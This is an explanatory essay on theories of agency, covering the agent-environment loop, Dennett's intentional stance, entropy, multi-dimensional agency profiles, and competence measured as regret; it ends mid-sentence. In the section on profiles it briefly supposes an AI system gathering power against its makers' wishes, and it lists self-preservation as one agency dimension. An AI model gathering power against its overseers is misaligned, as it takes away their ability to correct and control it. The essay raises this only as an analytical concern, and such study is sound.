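# Dimensions of Agency and the Interactionist View of Agents and Environments

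## Agents, environments and the two questions about agency

Agency is the capacity of a system to act in the world towards ends. A person planning a journey has agency, and on most accounts so does a dog digging for a bone, but a stone does not. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the word, with overlapping but different definitions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define it as a capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. The definition on LessWrong, an online forum, adds success, describing agency as acting effectively with an environment to achieve one's goals. A fox that hunts all night and catches nothing has less agency than a luckier fox under the LessWrong definition, but perhaps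 just as much under Chai and Railton's.

### The loop of actions and observations

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies systems learning by trial and error, has terms that apply to both foxes and machines. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and produces actions, and that people credit with some degree of agency. Its *environment* is everything outside the agent that receives its actions and supplies its observations. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far, and the agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, for selecting the next action given the history.

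A thermostat set to 20 degrees can receive two observations, "too cold" and "warm enough", and produce two actions, "boiler on" and "boiler off". Its policy is to turn the boiler on when it observes "too cold" and off when it observes "warm enough". The boiler, the air in the room and an open window belong to the environment. Part of the history might be "too cold", "boiler on", "too cold", "boiler on", "warm enough", "boiler off".

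*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) states the same idea formally, with very few assumptions. Let *A* be a finite set of possible actions and *O* a finite set of possible observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function that takes any history ending in an observation and returns a probability for every action in *A*. An environment is a function that takes any history ending in an action and returns a probability for every observation in *O*. Together they generate a sequence *A*₁, *O*₁, *A*₂, *O*₂, … with no fixed end. The agent's function takes the whole history as input, so an agent may have a memory, but it doesn't need one, since the thermostat's next action depends only on the latest reading.

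The environment can be arbitrarily complex, but *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that the agent receives only observations, which need not reveal the environment's full state. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe one way this can happen. Each action changes the state of the world, and a "perceptual filter" then determines what the agent receives of the new state. They also separate the agent function, an abstract rule, from the program that implements it. Later work often drops the distinction between the rule and the thing that follows it. For example, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy. The distinction is worth keeping for questions about agency, because a thermostat is a physical object that can be moved to another room, while a policy is a mathematical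 object.

These definitions don't require an agent to have a goal, so a device that switches a boiler on and off at random satisfies them as well as a thermostat does. The definitions are also symmetric, as Abel and colleagues remark. Swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The room could then count as an agent that observes boiler commands and "acts" by having a temperature. The loop therefore describes an exchange between two parties, and whoever applies it must decide which of them, if either, to call an agent.

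### Six test cases

Any account of agency has to give some verdict on the following systems, and people's intuitions about them pull apart.

| System | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| A rock rolling downhill | the push of slope and gravity, at a stretch | its movements |
| A thermostat | temperature against a set point | boiler on, boiler off |
| A swimming bacterium | concentration of nutrients around it | swim on, or tumble to a new heading |
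| A chess engine | the opponent's moves | its own moves |
| A chat model that waits for prompts | the user's messages | its replies |
| The same model in a loop with tools | messages, results of commands, contents of files and web pages | messages, commands, edits, clicks |

The bacterium is a harder case than the old puzzles of the rock and the thermostat. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so it drifts towards food without steering. Chai and Railton discuss a similar case, the larva of a sponge, which has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. They see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent. A grain of sand in the same current may follow a similar path,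 but they hold that the two differ fundamentally, because the larva's movements are best explained as organised around a task.

The chess engine is highly skilled at one game and can do nothing else. The chat model fits the loop easily. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) treats the user's possible messages as the observations and the model's possible messages as the actions. But the model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it stops when its reply is complete. In the last case, a *harness*, the software around an AI model that manages its context, memory, tools and actions, passes the result of each command back to the model and calls it again. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) describes an arrangement of this general kind, in which an agent uses the Web through a computer terminal, with keystrokes and mouse movements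 as actions and the pixels on the screen as observations. The model inside the harness can have exactly the same parameters as the chat model.

### Degree and location

Asking whether a system is an agent raises two questions. The first is in what respects, and to what degree, it is an agent. The second is whether agency lies in the system or in its interactions with the world.

The simplest answer to the question of degree is that a system either is an agent or is not. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) instead treats agency as graded, so that AI systems are agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. Chai and Railton doubt that a single scale is enough, and represent each agent as a point in a space of several dimensions.

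In the LessWrong definition, a rock lacks agency for internal reasons, because it has no goals and cannot act, while a child who is not allowed to act as it chooses lacks agency for external reasons. If the second example is right, a change in the child's surroundings can give or take away agency without changing the child, so agency cannot be purely internal. The natural reply is that the child keeps its agency and lacks only the opportunity to use it. Much of the dispute over where agency is located depends on which of these descriptions one accepts.

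The two versions of the chat model raise the same difficulty. Suppose the version with tools is more of an agent than the version that waits. Nothing inside the model accounts for the difference, so interactionists, who hold that agency lies in the interactions between a system and its environment, can cite the case as support. An opponent can answer that the harness is part of the agent, so the comparison is between two different systems, and the larger one has more agency inside it. That answer depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

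The two questions are independent. Someone could consistently hold that agency comes in many degrees and lies wholly within the organism, or that it is all or nothing and exists only in the interaction between an organism and its environment.

### The intentional stance

The loop does not include goals, but the definitions at the start of this section all depend on them, or at least on purposeful action. The best-known account of when a system has a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated this as a question about prediction.

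Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. A player taking the *physical stance* would use the laws of physics to calculate the machine's future electrical states, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A player taking the *design stance* would assume that the machine follows its program as its makers intended. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the machine as rational, ascribing to it the goal of winning and information about the board, and working out which move would be best. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that this helps even when it fails to single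 out one move, because perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. He answers that this description doesn't improve the prediction, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of the rolling rock. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues raise the objection with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which one can describe as having that goal. They argue that any system with outputs admits some such description, so separating meaningful goals from trivial ones takes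 a further principle, and they cite Dennett's appeal to usefulness as one candidate.

One objection is that the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is using it. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the extreme version of this objection, in which Martians of vastly superior intelligence might predict human beings particle by particle, also without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replies that such Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what those movements have in common. In his view, adopting the stance is a free choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

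There is still disagreement over whether the success of the intentional stance shows that a system really is an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the stance a pragmatic strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett's work offers support for both views. In 1971 he wrote that his definition does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behaviour. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. The pragmatic view therefore fits the 1971 paper much better than the 1981 one.

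Settling that dispute would still leave the question of degree partly open. The intentional stance has only one measure of degree, roughly how much assuming goals improves prediction, and several things affect that measure at once. A clumsy chess program may be organised around checkmate just as firmly as a strong one, yet its moves are harder to predict from that goal because the stance assumes rational choice. Stephen Stich, in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, objects to this assumption, which he calls an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality", and proposes a version of the intentional system without it. High predictability within a narrow field has the opposite effect, overstating the degree of agency. Dennett himself called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", since playing chess is all it does.

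Dennett gives some support to both sides on where agency is located. He notes that one could detach a thermostat's control mechanism from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Whatever "belief" it has is about the boiler only because somebody attached it to the boiler. As it gains eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to place anywhere else without reorganising it. He describes a "two-way constraint of growing specificity between the device and the environment". An interactionist can welcome that description, but Dennett says the process results in a representation of the environment in the organisation of the system, and so inside it.

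### Entropy and mutual information

Some measures of agency avoid talk of goals and count influence instead, in *bits*. They rest on two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity *X* is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(*X*) = Σ p(*x*) log₂ (1/p(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the possible values *x* and p(*x*) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. The *mutual information* between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*:

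I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*),

where H(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known.

MacKay (2003), in the textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the example of a noisy disk drive that flips each bit with a probability of 10%. Suppose that the bit written is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Before reading the disk, the user is uncertain by 1 bit. If the drive returns a 1, the original was a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1. The uncertainty left over is

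0.1 × log₂ (1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits,

and the same holds if the drive returns a 0. Each bit read therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the bit written. One might have expected 0.9, given that nine bits in ten arrive intact, but the user does not know which nine. At a flip rate of 50% the mutual information falls to zero. At 100% it is back to a full bit, because a drive that inverts everything is perfectly informative to anyone who knows that it does so.

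The same calculation applies to the loop, with the action replacing the bit written and the next observation replacing the bit read. For example, a boiler might do the opposite of its command one time in ten, while a thermostat senses whether the boiler is running. If on and off commands are equally likely at every step, regardless of what came before, each command carries about 0.53 bits of information about what the thermostat senses next. The figure would be the same if coin tosses controlled the boiler instead of the thermostat.

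## Why agency is described along several dimensions

The intentional stance gives one measure of how much agency something has, which is enough for some comparisons. A nerve cell or a motion-sensitive light switch gives a fixed response to a stimulus, and Chai and Railton credit neither with much agency. They argue that agents above that level are hard to rank on a single scale. A bacterium swims throughout its life without prompting, but it cannot plan. A chess engine can look many moves ahead, but some engines do nothing until a user enters a position. A bacterium and an engine of this kind each have an ability the other lacks, so neither is clearly more of an agent.

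Several authors have therefore replaced the single scale with a list of dimensions, and a system can rate high or low on each. Most of these dimensions fall into three groups. *Competence* is how well a system attains a given goal across a stated set of environments. *Autonomy* is how far its behaviour originates in the system rather than in its surroundings, users or designers. *Responsiveness* is how much its behaviour changes when its observations or the consequences of its actions change. These groups are only meant to make the lists easier to compare, and no list consists of exactly these three dimensions.

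### What the lists contain

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, describe agency in terms of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Chai and Railton name seven capacities. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, list eight dimensions, four of which are aspects of adaptation.

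All of these lists except that of MacDermott and colleagues include autonomy, but they define it differently. Floridi and Sanders call a system autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, which a ticking clock seems to do. Dung's criterion is whether a system can function without intentional intervention from outside. A minimally autonomous system sets itself in motion, as animals do. ChatGPT does not meet this condition because it waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learnt than on innate or built-in knowledge. A cat is highly autonomous because it gains new preferences over its lifetime. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, ranging from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs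 every task without oversight. For Chai and Railton, a system is autonomous to the extent that it exercises its other six capacities without outside control.

The entries on responsiveness differ mainly in how finely they divide it. Floridi and Sanders call a system interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. An ordinary thermostat is interactive but not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders apply all three of their criteria at a *level of abstraction*, the set of observable features someone chooses to describe a system by. A thermostat that learns its users' habits is therefore adaptable as those users observe it, but may not be to an engineer who can read its program and see a single fixed rule for processing data.

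MacDermott and colleagues define adaptation with causal graphs. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green, and he would water it less if someone replaced it with a variety that needs less water. One can ask how fast he adjusts (*speed*), how his lawn fares afterwards compared with before (*effectiveness*), which changes in his surroundings he can adjust to (*robustness*), and which changes in his goals he can adjust to (*retargetability*). Two of Chai and Railton's capacities also concern adaptation. *Representation* is the capacity to detect and represent the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available. *Learning* is the capacity to revise expectations when outcomes differ from them.

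The entries under competence are more mixed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *goal complexity* is lowest when a system pursues one goal directly, higher when it breaks a goal into subgoals and balances them, and highest when it generates new goals without limit. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) restates *generality* as the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. Dung's *planning* measures how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another, but only counts such decisions if the system has learnt that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Chai and Railton divide similar abilities into *expectation* (assigning expected values to the available behaviours), *decision-making* (selecting and starting one of them) and *planning and self-monitoring* (carrying out sequences of actions over time).

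MacDermott and colleagues instead list *degrees of freedom*, the range of options open to a system, and *influence*, the difference its choices make. Both are means to competence but don't guarantee it, since a person with many options and great influence can still choose badly.

*Efficacy* is another dimension, closely related to autonomy. Dung calls a system efficacious if its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without going through someone else. A language model that only produces text lacks efficacy, because a person has to act on the text. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes, has less agency in this one respect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of efficacy combines the impact of a system's actions with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, physical, or reachable only through human intermediaries. Efficacy, at least,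 therefore depends on more than the model itself, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and tools.

### Entries that fit badly

Four entries do not fit neatly into the three groups. Goal-directedness comes before all three. In Dung's minimal sense, a system is goal-directed when it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them against disturbance. He counts bacteria but not pocket calculators as goal-directed, because a calculator does not keep seeking any state. Competence measures how well a system attains a goal, so it presupposes one.

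Dung also describes a more demanding level of goal-directedness, *goal-directed control*, in which a system represents how valuable an outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it. A system under *habitual control* has learnt only which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. A rat under goal-directed control presses less, while one acting from habit keeps pressing.

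MacDermott and colleagues define *coherence* as the similarity of the goals behind a system's different decisions. A government can pursue an infrastructure project for decades, while early language agents such as AutoGPT quickly strayed from their goals. An incoherent system might still handle each step competently, on its own initiative and with close attention to its surroundings. *Self-preservation* is a particular tendency that a system may have or lack. GPS navigation systems lack it, although they are somewhat goal-directed.

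*Intentionality* concerns what goes on inside the system. On Dung's account, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. He does not require the system to be conscious. Two systems could behave alike for a long time, and so rate the same on competence, autonomy and responsiveness, even if only one acted for reasons.

| List | Competence | Autonomy | Responsiveness | Fits badly |
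|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | none | autonomy | interactivity, adaptability | none |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | efficacy, goal complexity, generality | autonomy | none | none |
| Dung | efficacy, planning | autonomy | none, though learning counts towards autonomy | goal-directedness, intentionality |
| Chai and Railton | expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring | autonomy | representation, learning | goal-directedness |
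| MacDermott and colleagues | degrees of freedom, influence | none | adaptation (speed, effectiveness, robustness, retargetability) | coherence, self-preservation |

In the table, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate entry for responsiveness, and Floridi and Sanders have none for competence. A machine that reacts to every input but achieves nothing could therefore do well on Floridi and Sanders's list and badly on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

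### Profiles instead of scores

Dung calls a system's set of ratings its *agency profile* and pictures it as a point in a space with five axes. He gives two main reasons for not reducing the profile to a single score.

One reason to describe agency along several dimensions is that people use the concept to explain different things. Dung holds that no single theory or dimension can explain them all. His dimensions correspond roughly to rival theories of agency. Minimal goal-directedness fits the view that every organism is an agent, while intentionality captures the classical view that agents act for reasons.

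The other reason is that profiles carry more information. Suppose a theory holds that all animals and AI systems are agents, and that agency has no degrees. It cannot then describe any difference in agency between a sponge and a chimpanzee. A theory that reserves agency for human beings has the same trouble with everything else. A profile can describe such differences, and Dung shows that it can also make sense of the cruder statements. "A has higher agency than B" may refer tacitly to one dimension. Taken literally, it is true if A rates at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. In symbols, if the ratings of A and B are *a*₁, …, *a*₅ and *b*₁, …, *b*₅, then A ranks above B when

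*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one *i*.

Economists call this relation *dominance*. "A is not an agent" is true if A fails to reach even the minimal level on any dimension.

The argument from information is the better of the two. If "agency" serves several purposes, one might conclude that the word is ambiguous and that five separate words would be better. Dung allows his account to be read either as a theory of what agency really is or as a proposal for a useful concept. The ambiguity does little harm if the account is a proposal, but if it is a theory, he needs some reason to think that the five dimensions belong together.

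The usefulness of rating agency on several dimensions is fairly clear, because different questions depend on different dimensions and a single score would hide the separate ratings. Dung suggests that planning may bear on whether it is wrong to kill a being, since death frustrates long-term goals. The ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them may bear on whether those interests matter morally at all. Someone worried that an AI system might gather power against its makers' wishes would look first at autonomy, efficacy and planning.

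### A bacterium and a chess engine

Suppose a chess engine has learned chess by playing against itself. A user types in a position, the engine recommends a move, and the user moves the piece. The table compares the engine with a bacterium on Dung's five dimensions, where 0 means absent, 1 minimal and 2 more than minimal. The ratings are illustrative.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
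| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | 0 | 2 |
| Intentionality | 0 | 0 |

The bacterium seeks some conditions and avoids others, starts its own activity, and acts directly on its surroundings. The engine has goal-directed control because it evaluates the positions its moves could lead to, and it looks several moves ahead. But it waits for its user to start it and needs the user to move the pieces. Each system ranks higher than the other on at least one dimension.

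Adding up the ratings gives the bacterium 3 points and the engine 4. That sum already assumes that every dimension counts equally. If autonomy and efficacy count double, the bacterium gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points and the engine still gets 4. With weights *w* for the dimensions, the bacterium comes out ahead whenever

*w*(autonomy) + *w*(efficacy) > *w*(goal-directedness) + 2 × *w*(planning).

The two profiles don't show whether this holds. Another weakness of the numbers is that a rating of 2 means more planning than a rating of 1, but not twice as much. The top level of planning could just as legitimately be labelled 3, which would widen the engine's lead.

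MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They treat AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a mixed case because it exceeds humans in coherence but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

Even a single dimension can contain hidden weights. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining a scale of impact with a scale of environments. A system that only observes gets E.0. For other systems, the grade rises one level with each step up in impact and with each step from simulated to mediated to physical environments. A machine with constrained effects on the physical world therefore gets E.3, as does one with comprehensive control of a simulation. This scheme in effect gives the two scales equal weight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

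Some systems can be ranked by agency without deciding how much weight each dimension should get. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) rates systems on environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. It rates an AI personal assistant at least as high as a robot vacuum cleaner on all five, and higher on some, so the assistant ranks higher overall under any positive weights.

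### Whether the dimensions are independent

Listing two dimensions separately adds nothing if they always rise and fall together. Dung claims that his dimensions, apart from goal-directedness, are conceptually independent, meaning that a system could, without contradiction, rate high on any combination of the other four and low on the rest. For example, a robot that waits for someone to press a button and then builds a wall unaided has efficacy but little autonomy, while a person with locked-in syndrome can plan and act for reasons but has very little efficacy.

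The claim is harder to defend than these examples suggest, because three of the four definitions involve learning. A system that has learnt nothing cannot be highly autonomous in Dung's sense. It also cannot plan, since he requires a learnt sensitivity to what outcomes make possible, or have beliefs, since it must be able to adjust them in the light of new evidence. Removing a system's ability to learn would therefore lower several of its ratings at once. The dimensions can still vary separately, because a system that learns may never start anything by itself, or may learn habits without learning to plan.

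Dimensions can be conceptually independent and still be strongly related in practice. Height and weight are different properties, but taller people tend to be heavier. Bent describes similar ties between her dimensions. *Temporal coherence*, her term for consistent operation over time through memory and awareness of state, helps a system learn, and better learning improves its model of how things change over time. She maintains that we can still assess each dimension separately. That seems right as long as the correlation is imperfect, since a doctor who knows a patient's height still has a reason to weigh the patient.

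Some evidence that the dimensions can vary separately comes from studies of people. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on how people assign causal responsibility, using scenarios that varied the AI system's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. Experimenters can therefore describe systems that differ in this way, but this doesn't establish that engineers can build them.

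*Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023) analysed conversations between pairs of designers working on a shared design, and measured each designer's agency by their influence on the result. Strong intentionality and motivation were associated with high agency. Strong self-efficacy, meaning that a designer pursued a preference over several turns, was instead associated with medium agency, where both designers had equal influence. The paper suggests that a designer has to keep arguing for a preference only when the other designer has influence too. This notion of agency is narrower than Dung's, but here one feature of agency doesn't simply rise with the overall level.

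Measurement choices are a more serious threat because they can make two dimensions identical. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines a system's autonomy level as the greatest task complexity at which it completes tasks from start to finish above a set success rate. By this measure, a system that works alone for a week and fails is less autonomous than one that needs a prompt to begin but completes slightly harder tasks than the first can. The measure also closely resembles Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's suggested measure of goal complexity, which is the length of the plans a system can reliably carry out. The same result could count as autonomy in one study and goal complexity in another. Keeping the dimensions separate requires a measure of autonomy that does not depend on success, such as how often a person has to step in.

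MacDermott and colleagues ask whether there is a "basis set of mutually independent agency dimensions" from which one could derive all the others, as two coordinates give any position on a map. They leave the question open.

### Whether the lists are arbitrary

Some differences between the lists are only in labelling. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which compares the attributes of agentic AI in 21 scholarly works, found temporal coherence only in Bent's paper, but other authors had discussed memory under headings such as learning from past interactions.

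Other differences are substantive. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes *preference rigidity* (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), *independent operation* (how far it can proceed without human oversight) and *goal persistence* (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Its stated aim is to define agency independently of intelligence, so it deliberately omits dimensions such as generality. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) divides AI agency into computational, social and legal dimensions because he wants criminologists to study how AI agents interact with one another. He also borrows an older definition of an agent from the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. It includes social ability, which is not a dimension in any of the five lists in the first table.

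The usual view is that a list of dimensions should suit its purpose. A regulator has reason to care about efficacy, and a biologist comparing animals may learn more by looking at planning. Dung adds that an account of agency should allow for agents of any origin and any material, and pick out something distinct from intelligence or sentience. It should also respect established usage, give definite verdicts in most cases and be informative. These requirements would exclude a list that included "has living cells", but many other lists would meet them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* calls its dimensions a starting point, and Bent says that others may add to hers.

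This flexibility lets the choice of dimensions determine which system ranks higher. Removing autonomy and efficacy from the table above makes the chess engine dominate the bacterium, while removing goal-directedness and planning instead makes the bacterium dominate the engine. Adding dimensions cannot resolve a comparison in which each system rates higher on some dimension, since each keeps its advantages. Anyone ranking two systems should therefore choose the dimensions before looking at the ratings, and explain what the ranking is for.

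### Matters of degree and conditions of entry

Some dimensions may be conditions for being an agent at all, which a system either meets or fails. Dung concedes this for goal-directedness. He considers a robot that picks its movements entirely at random. Strictly speaking, it starts its own behaviour and affects the world unaided, but he denies that it has any autonomy or efficacy in the relevant sense, because he thinks real independence requires goals of one's own. A system that rates zero for goal-directedness therefore rates zero on every other dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise deny that something with no goal, or no influence on its environment, is an agent, yet they include both cases as the lowest levels of their scales.

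Bent separates the two kinds of requirement. To qualify as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. She rates a system on the five dimensions only if it meets these requirements. Simple chatbots and programs that only classify images do not. Her approach handles the random robot more neatly than Dung's, since one can say that the robot starts itself without calling it an agent.

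Agency can have conditions and still come in degrees, just as a person must have some money to be rich but can be more or less rich. The difficulty is deciding where to set the conditions. Bacteria meet Dung's, since he requires only minimal goal-directedness, but they would presumably fail Bent's requirement of multi-step planning. Conditions can also be too weak. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Giacomo Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. If so, either each tentacle is an agent in its own right or the criteria are not sufficient for agency. He uses the case in arguing that existing AI systems are not agents in the way that human beings and other organisms are.

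### One property behind the list

The most interesting objection to the lists is that, even if they are accurate, they don't explain why their entries so often occur together. Animals that learn also tend to have goals and act on their own initiative. A single underlying property might explain this better than a list, much as one infection explains a fever, a cough and a headache. Someone with this *unitary* view could say that agency is the capacity to pursue goals, and that the entries are its parts or symptoms.

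Chai and Railton's account can be used to support this view. They call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind", meaning that when the capacities occur in one system, they work together to let it pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. The definitions also depend on one another. Expectation combines representation with goals, learning corrects expectations, and autonomy is the independent exercise of the other capacities. These connections also give Dung the reason he needed for thinking that his dimensions belong together.

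But Chai and Railton still prefer a space of several dimensions, in which clusters may correspond to different types of agent. Systems can cluster for reasons other than a single shared property. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that evolution has probably selected for all their dimensions together, because an animal that pursued food well but made no effort to stay alive would leave few descendants. Artificial systems need not face that pressure. If the suggestion is right, these dimensions should occur together in organisms but separately in machines.

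Dung observes that every living thing has goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy in at least a minimal form, so those dimensions do little to distinguish animals from one another. They are useful for describing artificial systems because some of those seem to have one dimension without the others. A language model that waits for prompts can have goals, in his minimal sense, without autonomy or efficacy. A defender of the unitary view can answer that such systems are incomplete agents, just as a patient can have an infection without a cough. Deciding between the two views would take careful ratings of many systems, but Bent describes her own sample ratings as purely illustrative.

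MacDermott and colleagues speculate that a system's influence, adaptation and coherence might each set an upper limit on its overall goal-directedness. Agency would then be a single quantity, limited by the system's weakest dimension. Even so, two systems with the same amount of agency could fall short for different reasons. One might understand exactly what to do but lack the means to do it, while the other had ample means but kept changing its aim. Better tools would increase the first system's agency but not the second's.

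## Competence as success at goals across environments

Competence depends only on success at a given goal in a given set of environments, so two systems that fall short for different reasons can be equally competent. For example, a chess engine that beats every member of a local club might lose every game to a stronger engine, and a player who wants to let a child win needs different skills from one who wants a title.

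A single success is weak evidence of competence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note after a yes and loses it after a no. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Testing players in many environments makes such luck less likely to decide the result.

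### Return and regret

Reinforcement learning represents a goal as a *reward*, a number that the environment sends to the agent along with each observation. The *return* is the total reward over a run, and the *expected return*, V, is its average over everything that chance might do. *Regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one:

regret = V* − V,

where V* is the highest expected return that any policy could attain in that environment.

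Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time. Always guessing "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and since no policy does better, its regret is zero. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so the same policy earns 18 cents a round on average and has a regret of 63 cents. A player who kept count of the heads and changed the guess accordingly would do well with either pair of coins.

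The length of the run also matters. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. A second agent explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 the second agent is ahead by 936 to 900. Neither agent is simply more competent, because the goal of earning reward is incomplete without a time limit.

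Regret is fairer than return when environments differ in difficulty, since it doesn't penalise a system for missing reward that no policy could get. But it can still overstate a system's competence. If an environment gives the highest reward whatever the agent does, every policy has zero regret, including doing nothing. Comparing the system with one that acts at random reveals such cases, because both do equally well.

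Success is different from influence. A boulder that falls on a road may hold up traffic for a week, but it has neither succeeded nor failed, because it had no goal. Measures of influence, such as empowerment (how much an agent's actions can affect its later observations), don't depend on whether the effects serve a goal.

Competence also differs from goal-directedness. A strong chess player who loses on purpose gets the same result as a weak one who loses while trying to win with every move, so we can't distinguish them by the result alone.

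### Choosing the weights

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, work in dry weather and in rain. A delivers 90% of its parcels on time in dry weather but only 20% in rain. B delivers 50% on time in dry weather and 70% in rain.

| | Dry | Rain | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

In a town where four days in five are dry, A's average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and B's is 0.54. In a town where three days in ten are dry, B averages 0.64 and A averages 0.41. Their averages are equal when five-ninths of days are dry. A buyer who cares most about the worst case should choose B in either town, since its lowest score is 0.5 and A's is 0.2.

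The weights here are easy to justify because they are the frequencies of dry and rainy days where the robot will work. No such frequencies exist for comparing the general competence of a robot, a chess engine and a person.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed a set of weights for this general case. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to competence, and they formalise it as

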